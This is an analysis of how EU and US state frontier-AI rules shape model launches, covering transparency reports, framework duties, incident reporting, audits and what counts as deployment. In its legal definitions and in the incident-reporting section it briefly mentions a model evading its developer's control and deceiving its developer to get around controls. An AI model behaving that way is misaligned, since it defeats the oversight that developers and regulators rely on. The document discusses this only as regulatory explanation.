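The result of the benchmark test depends heavily on the margin a company allows. Suppose a new model and the reference model are equally capable and are compared on ten independent benchmarks. Chance alone puts the new model ahead about half the time on each, so the probability that it scores no higher than the reference on any of them is 1 in 1,024. If the company allows a lead of two standard errors on each benchmark (a standard error is the typical size of the chance differences), the probability of passing all ten rises to about 79%. A strict reading would therefore disqualify nearly every model, including an exact copy of the reference. But the appendix also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which favours a stricter test, so two careful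 companies could easily choose different margins.

Small gains can also add up. A model that qualifies as similarly safe and has completed the rest of the process can serve as the reference for the next one. If each release gains 2 points on a benchmark and the company treats each gain as minor, the fifth release is 10 points above the last model that outsiders tested. The Code doesn't require a comparison with that earlier model. An official who read the five Model Reports side by side would probably notice the total gain, since each report has to justify its comparison.

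The exemption applies separately to each risk. A new model with better programming skills might be similarly safe on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks, so outsiders would test it only for cyberattacks. The company still has to run its own tests and file a Model Report. Few flagship models could qualify for every risk, because a company normally launches a flagship when it is clearly more capable than the last one. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of July 2025. Companies may use these as reference models, but a leading developer's next flagship will outperform them by a wide margin.

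ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, criticises this exemption because even models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom people use them. The comparison partly covers use, since the company has to consider how harm could happen and factors such as the tools a model can access. ALLAI's objection is stronger when applied to who makes the comparison. The company makes it alone, and if it is wrong, it will not have hired the outside evaluators who might have caught the mistake.

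### The interim report

A company that has finished its assessment but not its paperwork can send the AI Office an interim Model Report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report only has to contain the company's reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk landscape. Everything else, including the detailed test records and the outside evaluators' reports, can follow in the full report.

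This saves writing time but very little testing time, since the company must still complete its full risk assessment before the launch. The company also can't explain why a 9% score on a dangerous task is acceptable until it has that score. At most, an outside evaluator that has finished its tests might write them up after the launch.

The company can use the extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith until 2 August 2026, even if they had not fully implemented every commitment. That promise has expired. The chapter doesn't specify when the AI Office must decide whether a company is acting in good faith, so the company could launch with an interim report and learn afterwards that it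 had missed the deadline. It would be wise to ask the AI Office before launching, especially if the Commission is already investigating it.

### An illustrative calendar

In this example with invented numbers, a company finishes its release candidate on a Monday. It needs 20 business days for evaluation and 5 to write the Model Report, so the legal work ends after 25 business days. The company approved its framework long before, and there are no public holidays. The delay is how much later the legal work ends than the product work, or zero if it doesn't end later.

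| Situation | Tests after the candidate is final | Writing before launch | Product work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow product work | 20 days | 5 days | 30 days | None |
| Fast product work | 20 days | 5 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Fast, with testing started two weeks early | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | None |
| Fast, and the model is similarly safe | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | None |
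| Fast, with an interim report | 20 days | 2 days | 15 days | 7 days |
| Slow, with the search for evaluators started late | 20 days of search, then 20 of tests | 5 days | 30 days | 15 days |

When product work takes six weeks, the Code adds no time and the company has a week to spare. But if a safeguard fails on the last day of testing, and the company needs a week to repair it and another to retest it, the work ends on day 35 and the launch slips by five business days.

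When product work takes three weeks, the launch slips by two weeks. Starting the evaluation two weeks early on a previous snapshot removes that delay if the early results still apply to the final candidate. If half of them don't, the company has to repeat five days of tests and the launch slips by a week.

The similarly safe case assumes that outside evaluators need the full four weeks while the company's own tests take two. Under that assumption, the legal work ends on day 15 if the company skips outside evaluation. If the company's own tests also take four weeks, skipping it saves no time and the launch still slips by two weeks.

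In this example, the interim report saves three of the five days of writing because the company still needs two days to write its reasons for proceeding. Even if the report took no time to write, the tests would end on day 20, five days after the product was ready.

All of these figures are too high if the company would have tested the model anyway. Suppose that without the Code it would have run the same four weeks of tests and spent three days on a system card. Its fast launch would then have happened on day 23, so the Code delays it by two days instead of ten. The real delays therefore depend heavily on what developers did before the Code. ALLAI thinks the framework and the Model Report effectively formalise the existing practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It means this as a criticism, but if it is right, the Code should add little time to those companies' launches.

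### How the periods changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already had many of the final Code's duties, but with different time limits.

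| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework ready | Before the final training run starts | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before launch |
| Time for evaluators | "Enough time" | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Review of whether the framework is adequate | Within four weeks of notification or every six months, whichever is sooner | Every 12 months after a launch, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
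| Outside evaluators' wait before publishing | 60 days | At most 30 business days, normally |
| Access for outside evaluators after launch | Within 30 days of a request, as a performance indicator | No time limit |
| Model Report | Due at launch | Due by launch |

The framework deadline became looser. In the example of a 90-day training run, the second draft would have required a framework before day 1, while the final text may allow it as late as day 72. This barely affects the launch date because both dates fall before training ends. The time for evaluators became more specific, which probably makes it harder for a company to justify one hurried week of testing. The 30-day target for access disappeared after the drafters abandoned all performance indicators, a change they announced in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

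The second draft also specified when the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. Signatories would have had to estimate a training run's computing power before starting it and, if the estimate exceeded the threshold, notify the AI Office within two weeks. The final safety chapter has no such rule and refers only to Article 52 of the Act, which is less exact.

Some respondents to the first draft called it onerous to require that the Model Report match the documents a company used internally to decide on a launch. The drafters said this rule might lead legal departments to insist on strict approval before staff could research risks. The second draft dropped it. A company now has to spend some time explaining its reasons to the AI Office in writing, but it doesn't need a lawyer to review every internal memo first.

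The deadline for the Model Report was one of the contested points. Providers told the drafters that compulsory outside assessment could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other groups insisted on mandatory outside testing before launch. The drafters kept outside assessment but limited it to certain cases. They also pointed out that the results would go into a report due only at launch, and that providers could disagree with the assessors' recommendations. So the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read the report before a launch because the drafters wanted to reassure companies that nobody would be approving their models.

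ALLAI objects that the Code "does not require model-specific reporting before deployment" and allows risky models to be released with little oversight beyond notification of training runs. This seems to conflict with its own summary of the Code, in which the AI Office receives the Model Report before a model enters the market. The final text requires the report "by the time" of launch, so a company that sends it an hour before has complied. ALLAI exaggerates when it describes the report as missing, but officials can do little on launch day with several hundred pages that arrive that morning.

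ALLAI also complains that, after a limited number of open feedback rounds, the Commission's process moved to several closed-door workshops with providers, and that the final text reflects little input from outside industry. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in their statement and recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027.

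## What must be published at launch in California, New York and Illinois?

In California, New York and Illinois, the main launch document is a transparency report that developers must publish on their websites, where officials read it too. The EU's Model Report instead goes to officials, and the public rarely sees any of it. The three states require almost the same contents in the transparency report but differ more in the related duties. New York makes large developers register and lets an office write further rules, while Illinois makes them pay for a yearly audit.

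### What the transparency report contains

Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish seven items about a new frontier model:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

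An employee could write these disclosures in an afternoon, mostly by copying from the product page. None of them covers safety tests, so a smaller frontier developer can comply without telling the public whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. For example, it might report that it tested whether the model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, found a small effect below its own threshold, had an outside laboratory repeat the test, and had a safety committee review the results. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code has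 to justify going without them.

These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice that harms thousands of people one at a time falls outside this definition, so a developer could leave it out of the report. The EU's list of systemic risks is wider and includes manipulating people and violating fundamental rights.

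A developer's revenue in the previous calendar year, not its spending, determines whether it counts as large. A start-up that raises $3 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $200 million in its first year of sales must publish only the seven basic items. If it earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers and don't have to publish a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York's law.

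### Publishing on launch day

Under SB 53, a developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. A report published the next morning is late, and one published a few hours after launch probably is too, though the law doesn't define "concurrently". The developer must also publish it "clearly and conspicuously", so an unlinked page wouldn't be enough.

SB 53 requires no waiting period or approval before launch. Developers don't file the report with anyone, and the act gives no official the power to delay a launch, even if the official finds a gap in the risk summary. The state laws also set no minimum testing time, whereas the EU's Code gives 20 business days as an example. A company that gets its final results on a Friday can write the summaries over the weekend and launch on Monday.

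Large developers will mostly use their system cards as the report, which the law allows, but a card must still contain every required item. System cards usually describe tests at length, and a company reusing an old template could easily omit a routine item, such as the list of supported languages.

The developer may remove information from the published documents if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. For example, it could write that it left out the names of the pathogens in a test for reasons of public safety. The duty to explain omissions is limited because the law requires only summaries. A company that leaves an embarrassing detail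 out of its summary can say that it was summarising rather than redacting, and so owes no explanation.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it also seems to cover a launch-day blog post or an interview with the chief executive. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. For example, a company that writes that its model gives novices no useful help with biology has probably not broken the law if an outside laboratory finds a new way to get such help a month later, but it probably has if its own staff had found that method before the launch.

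Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalties apply only to large developers, as in New York. Officials can't see a company's test records, so evidence of a misleading report would probably have to come from employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engrossed Illinois bill has almost the same protections. New York's final act has none, although an earlier draft of the RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers.

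### How a company's own framework can delay its launch

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies above them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", so every large developer has to describe some kind of review before a launch. The developer can choose a single meeting or a month of testing, but it must then do what it has described.

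Suppose a company's framework promises that outside testers will attack the safeguards for ten business days whenever a model crosses its biological-weapons threshold. A model that is otherwise ready to launch on Monday 20 April crosses the threshold in its last capability tests, and the outside testers work from 13 to 24 April. The earliest lawful launch is Monday 27 April, a week late. If the company launches on 20 April anyway, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a breach of the framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A watchdog group's February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this duty to follow the framework.

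The company could also change its framework on 17 April, cutting the promised ten days of testing to the five that testers have just completed, and launch on time. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might not see the change until 17 May, nearly four weeks after the launch.

A prosecutor could reply that a company must follow the version on its website until it replaces it. The text gives this some support, since it requires the company to comply with and publish the same document, but doesn't settle the question. The launch-day report would also be hard to write, because it has to summarise the steps the company took to follow its framework. A summary based on an unpublished new version would probably mislead readers who could see only the old one. A company planning to rely on a new version would therefore be wise to publish it before the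 launch, though it would then have to explain the change in public when that would be especially unwelcome.

### How the ban on risky launches disappeared

California and New York both considered banning the launch of models that were too dangerous, but neither enacted a ban. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the act became law on 29 September.

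New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with a similar ban. This version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk's note *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amendments replaced the whole article, and the new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include the ban.

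| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
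| Models of unreasonable risk | Ban on deploying them | No ban |
| Safeguards before launch | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Public summaries of assessments and results |
| Court orders against a developer | Attorney general can seek them | Not in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
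| Registration | None | Disclosure statement |
| In force | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

If the days are counted literally, the June version took effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. New York may therefore have banned the launch of unreasonably risky models for about a week, though presumably no one enforced the ban.

Under the ban, the developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable, as under the final text, and could have launched without a waiting period. The attorney general could have challenged the decision afterwards. But the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a deployment, which the final act doesn't provide for, and the company would have risked a penalty ten times the final act's. Its lawyers would probably have wanted a written opinion on the risk before each launch.

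The final act also sets no outside standard for how much risk is too much. If two companies' models show equally dangerous biological knowledge in the same test, a company with a strict threshold in its framework has to hold its model back, while one with a loose threshold can launch. Under the June version, the second company might have broken the law by launching, even if it had followed its own framework. Under the final version, it has to publish a truthful summary, and readers can judge the risk for themselves.

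Companies could reasonably object that no court had ever decided what counted as an "unreasonable" risk from an AI model, and that they'd face a $10 million penalty if they guessed wrong. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy law think tank, listed the ban under "Strict Liability". That label seems too strong, because strict liability normally applies however careful a company was, and here a court would have had to ask whether the risk was reasonable.

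The amendments broadened the law in some ways. A developer now has to consider risks to more than 50 people instead of 100. The June version also excluded most harm that a person caused with a model's help, unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of those activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the final version dropped this language. Now the model only has to contribute materially to the harm, so a large developer has to assess some unlikely cases of terrorism that it could have ignored under the June text.

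By contrast, the start-up with $3 billion from investors and little revenue now has to publish only the seven basic items. The June version counted spending on computing power, so the start-up would have had the full set of duties once it had spent $100 million on training frontier models.

### What New York requires beyond California's rules

California and New York list the same contents for frameworks and transparency reports, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' documents as identical, but the difference in wording could matter to a company that hopes to avoid commitments by writing vaguely. A company will probably publish one framework for all the states, so New York's wording may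 in practice raise the standard in California.

New York also requires large developers to register by filing a short disclosure statement. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The office publishes the names of the developers that have filed, which will give outsiders a first official list of large frontier developers.

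The registration portal has been open since 10 November 2026. The duty to register covers operating a frontier model as well as launching one, so a large developer that already serves one to customers in New York has to register by 1 January 2027, even if it plans no new release.

Registration could still affect a launch in the unusual case where the reported facts change materially just beforehand, because a developer must renew its statement after any such change. For example, if a private company closes a funding round the week before a launch and a new investor gets 6% of the company, the old statement is no longer accurate, and the company is not allowed to deploy without a current one. The update should take a lawyer less than a day, and New York's law sets no waiting period after filing.

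New York's office in the Department of Financial Services could have more influence on launches in the long run. It may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send it frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services can only make rules that accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's, and any other change requires the legislature to amend the law. New York's office might one day require developers to send it their transparency reports a week before launch, which would set a fixed interval where none exists now. An approval step would be harder to justify under a power that covers reporting and publication. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls parts of the act "a marked departure" from California's law, and this power may be one of them.

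A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to New York's office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery. Illinois's bill also has a 72-hour limit. In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

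The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception could happen in the last weeks before a launch, while staff are using the model for their own work. The developer would then have to report it within three days in New York, but the reporting rule wouldn't require it to postpone the launch. If the summary in its transparency report left out the episode, that might well be misleading.

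### The yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted its law quickly and with little opposition. SB 315 dates from January 2025, but its contents probably came from four amendments its sponsor filed between 11 and 21 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). LegiScan lists no House amendments, so the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly should match the text Governor JB Pritzker signed.

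Under that text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must check compliance with the publication and framework rules and with the ban on false statements, which is in the same section of the law.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and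 a redacted copy of the report.

None of these audit steps has to happen before a launch. If a company launches models in February, June and November 2028 and receives its audit report on 15 December, it must publish the report by 14 January 2029. The public would then learn, eleven months after the February launch, whether the company followed its framework for that model. This example assumes that the audit starts promptly. The text requires the developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first public report could easily come later.

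The audit can still create some work before a launch. An auditor who arrives in autumn needs evidence that the safety review in February took place, such as minutes, test logs and the names of those who approved the release, so staff have to save these at the time. This is very quick at a company that already keeps good records, but one that makes decisions in chat messages will need somebody to write them up properly, perhaps spending an hour or two on each.

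The auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules but doesn't judge whether they were strict enough, so the company with the looser of the two thresholds could easily pass its audit.

The draft of New York's RAISE Act that protected unpaid advisers also required annual independent audits. These would have started as soon as the act took effect, with the same 90-day allowance for new large developers. The legislature passed a later version without the audit requirement. Illinois's provision repeats several phrases from the earlier draft almost word for word, including the one about assessing whether the company has given senior staff real responsibility for compliance.

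Illinois does require a large developer to provide its risk summaries in a machine-readable format on launch day, so that others can check claims about models more easily. The rule that lets a system card serve as the transparency report covers the report's contents, but the format requirement is in a separate paragraph. A company that publishes its card only as a PDF might therefore comply in California and New York but break the Illinois rule. It can avoid this by putting a structured copy of the summaries online with the card. The bill doesn't define "machine-readable", and an ordinary web page may be enough.

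### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies that dislike different rules in different states have asked it to do so for AI. The first big attempt was a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

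In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The newspaper describes the bill as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which it considers the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive federal AI rules.

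The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several ways. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. The largest developers would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their frameworks and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois auditors don't judge whether the risk is acceptable. The bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. If thieves copied a model, the incident would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt.

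State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties. States would keep some role in supervision, but a state that had lost its own law would have much less freedom than it has now.

California's act applies only as far as federal law allows. Illinois also requires its agency to designate federal rules that are at least roughly equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the Illinois act. California and New York let federal rules replace their own only for incident reports. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without overriding state law, a developer could probably use its federal verifier to meet the Illinois audit duty, but it would still have to publish a transparency report for California.

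Law firms disagree about how badly the present system needs replacing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging de facto national standard. OpenAI prefers the second description. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it has endorsed the shared state model as a basis for national rules and calls the process "reverse federalism". DLA Piper's description fits launch documents better, since one careful system card with a machine-readable copy should satisfy all three states. The states differ on registration, incident deadlines and audits, which rarely affect a launch date.

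The states have carried on in the meantime, so a developer planning a launch for early 2027 has to prepare for all three laws.

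## Do previews, limited releases and updates count as launches?

Developers rarely release a new model to everyone at once. Outside testers might get it in March, fifty companies in April and the public in June, by which time engineers have probably changed it more than once. The laws attach their main duties to one moment in this sequence, usually when the first outside customer can use the model for their own work, however few customers have access.

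### What "deploy" means in California and New York

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving the model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. The final RAISE Act, on the New York State Legislature's site, has the same definition and exemption.

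Under SB 53's definition, releasing a model to one third party counts as a launch, whether or not that party pays. Calling the release a preview or a beta makes no difference. The third party doesn't have to be in California, so a company that launched only in Japan would arguably still have to publish its report. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

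Neither act defines "primary purpose". Suppose a developer gives a bank access to its release candidate for four weeks. If the bank runs an agreed set of tests and reports the results, it is evaluating the model. If it uses the model to rewrite its payment software and sends weekly comments, it is mostly a customer. The wording concerns why the developer made the model available, so the developer's reasons probably matter more than the bank's. An investigator would likely look at whether the bank paid, had to report anything, and lost access when the tests ended.

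Developers sometimes post unreleased models under code names on public websites where anyone can compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They do this mainly to evaluate the models, so they could claim the exemption even if a hundred thousand people used them.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's site, had a wider definition. It included using a frontier model or making it "foreseeably available" to third parties. The first part might have covered use by the developer's own staff. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul wrote that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

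### What counts as placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a model available on the Union market, and "making available" as supplying it, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model), through a cloud service or as a download, and copying it onto a customer's own machines.

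Building the model into a chatbot or phone app also counts, so a company can't avoid the duties by selling only a finished product. One example covers certain models that a company uses only for internal processes.

All the examples refer to the Union market, so a launch in the United States alone doesn't start the EU's pre-launch duties. But if a developer sells access to an American firm that builds the model into an app for German customers, the Commission considers the model to be on the Union market and the developer to be its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly ruling out any distribution or use in the EU. If the American firm then launched the app in Germany anyway, it would become the provider and would have to document how the developer trained the model.

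The EU has no explicit exemption for outside testers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market, and this exclusion seems to cover a laboratory that a developer hires to attack a candidate model. A free trial for likely customers is harder to classify. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission promised to clarify how the duties apply during development but explained very little. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

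### Four kinds of release

| Release | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get a candidate | No deployment, if evaluation is the main purpose | Probably not on the market |
| Selected companies get a preview for their own work | Deployment | On the market once a company can use it in the EU |
| The public gets access in stages | Deployment at the first stage | On the market at the first stage that includes the EU |
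| Anyone can download the weights | Deployment | On the market once people in the EU can download them |

California and EU law can treat models on comparison websites differently. A developer that uses one of these websites to evaluate a model may be exempt in California. But European users can reach the model there free of charge, and the developer has commercial reasons for letting them, so the Commission could reasonably conclude that the model is on the market.

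Downloadable weights (the file of the model's parameters) are the simplest case, because the state definition mentions copying and modification. Uploading the file to a public repository makes the developer the provider, even if another company runs the site. Developers can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so all documents and safeguards have to be ready on the first day.

A company might sell API access to a model in May and publish the weights in August. In California, its transparency report would be due in May. It doesn't seem to need another in August, because the model is neither new nor modified, even though people who download the weights can train away its refusals. A signatory of the Code of Practice would have to update its Model Report, because its reasons for accepting the risks in May probably relied on filters and monitoring that the company ran itself,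 which don't work when other people run the model on their own computers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic published a system card the same day.

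Mythos very probably exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The partners were using it to examine their own software rather than to evaluate the model, so the testing exemption probably does not apply, and the transparency report was probably due on 7 April. A system card published that day would have been on time. If Anthropic had given a partner the model in March to test whether it worked, that use would have been exempt, but ordinary security work would not.

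The EU position is less certain. Several partners employ engineers in the EU. If Anthropic let those engineers use the model there, it arguably placed the model on the Union market, and as a signatory it would have owed the AI Office a Model Report by then. The free usage credits it offered partners make no difference, because free supply counts. If Anthropic limited use to the United States, it owed nothing yet. That would be true even if Microsoft sent European customers a repair written with the help of Mythos, since the repair doesn't contain the model.

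OpenAI used a faster staged rollout for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. On 3 September it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, and said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access over the following days. California's deadline for the transparency report was therefore 3 September. A company can't meet it with an announcement about cyber risk alone, because the report must also cover the company's assessments of other catastrophic risks.

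In the EU, the Model Report was due on the first day anyone there could use Astra. If the first group of organisations was entirely American, OpenAI had a few extra days at most to submit it. Astra came out a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, whereas Mythos Preview came out while the AI Office was still promising signatories leniency. New York's act was not yet in force when either model came out.

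The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group and plans to offer looser safeguards to more users through the Daybreak programme. In the Code by Samwald and colleagues, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. OpenAI's Model Report therefore has to cover both versions and explain how their risks differ. The state laws don't mention versions that differ only in their safeguards. If OpenAI offered the less restricted version to another 200 companies next spring, it might need a new transparency report, depending on how its framework defines a substantial modification.

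### When does an update need new documents?

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither state's act defines that phrase. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they have no written criterion for deciding which versions qualify.

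Two companies could lawfully treat the same update differently. Suppose an update uses 5% more training computation and raises the model's score on a hacking test from 30% to 45%. A company whose framework requires a new report only when an update adds at least 10% more computation would publish nothing. A company whose framework requires one after a gain of at least 10 points on a dangerous task would have to publish, which would give the public much more useful information.

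California seems unlikely to settle the meaning of "substantially modified" soon. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover that phrase. New York's office could try to define it in a rule, and from 2028 the office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends.

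The EU takes almost the opposite approach. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its main training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Orrick reports that under the consultation draft a provider's own modifications could create a new model, but that the final guidelines ruled this out.

The rule is different for companies that modify another developer's model. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, it still has the same model. If another company bought the model and did the same extra training, the Commission would normally treat that company as the provider of a new model, because the extra training used more than a third of the original number of operations. The company's duties would be limited to the modification.

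A provider therefore places a model on the EU market only once for each main training run, however many versions it releases. Afterwards it must keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risks, including before key decisions. If a company released a model before August 2025 and releases a far stronger version in 2026, built on the same main training run, it could argue that this is still the old model and that the extension to August 2027 applies. The Commission would probably resist, since some very capable models would otherwise stay undocumented for another year.

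The Code has a stricter rule on updates for signatories. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, access to additional tools, and more computing power for each answer. If the change was deliberate, the signatory must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before releasing it.

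The AI Office may see the updated report only after the release, because a signatory has five business days to send it. A company could approve an update on Monday, release the updated model on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday. It can also delay the updated report by sending an interim one first, as it can with the original report.

### Developers that release new versions every few weeks

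The Code's rule is difficult for a developer that releases a new version every three weeks, or 15 business days. If every version needs the full 25-business-day process from the earlier calendar, versions that finish training on days 0, 15 and 30 can be released on days 25, 40 and 55. The company can still release one every three weeks, but customers get each version five weeks after its training ends. Two assessments also overlap for ten of every 15 business days, so the company needs more evaluators.

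The overlap also causes a problem when a model fails a test. If evaluators discover on day 20 that the first version can help with a serious cyberattack, engineers will already have finished the second version, which probably has the same ability, and the company will have to repair both.

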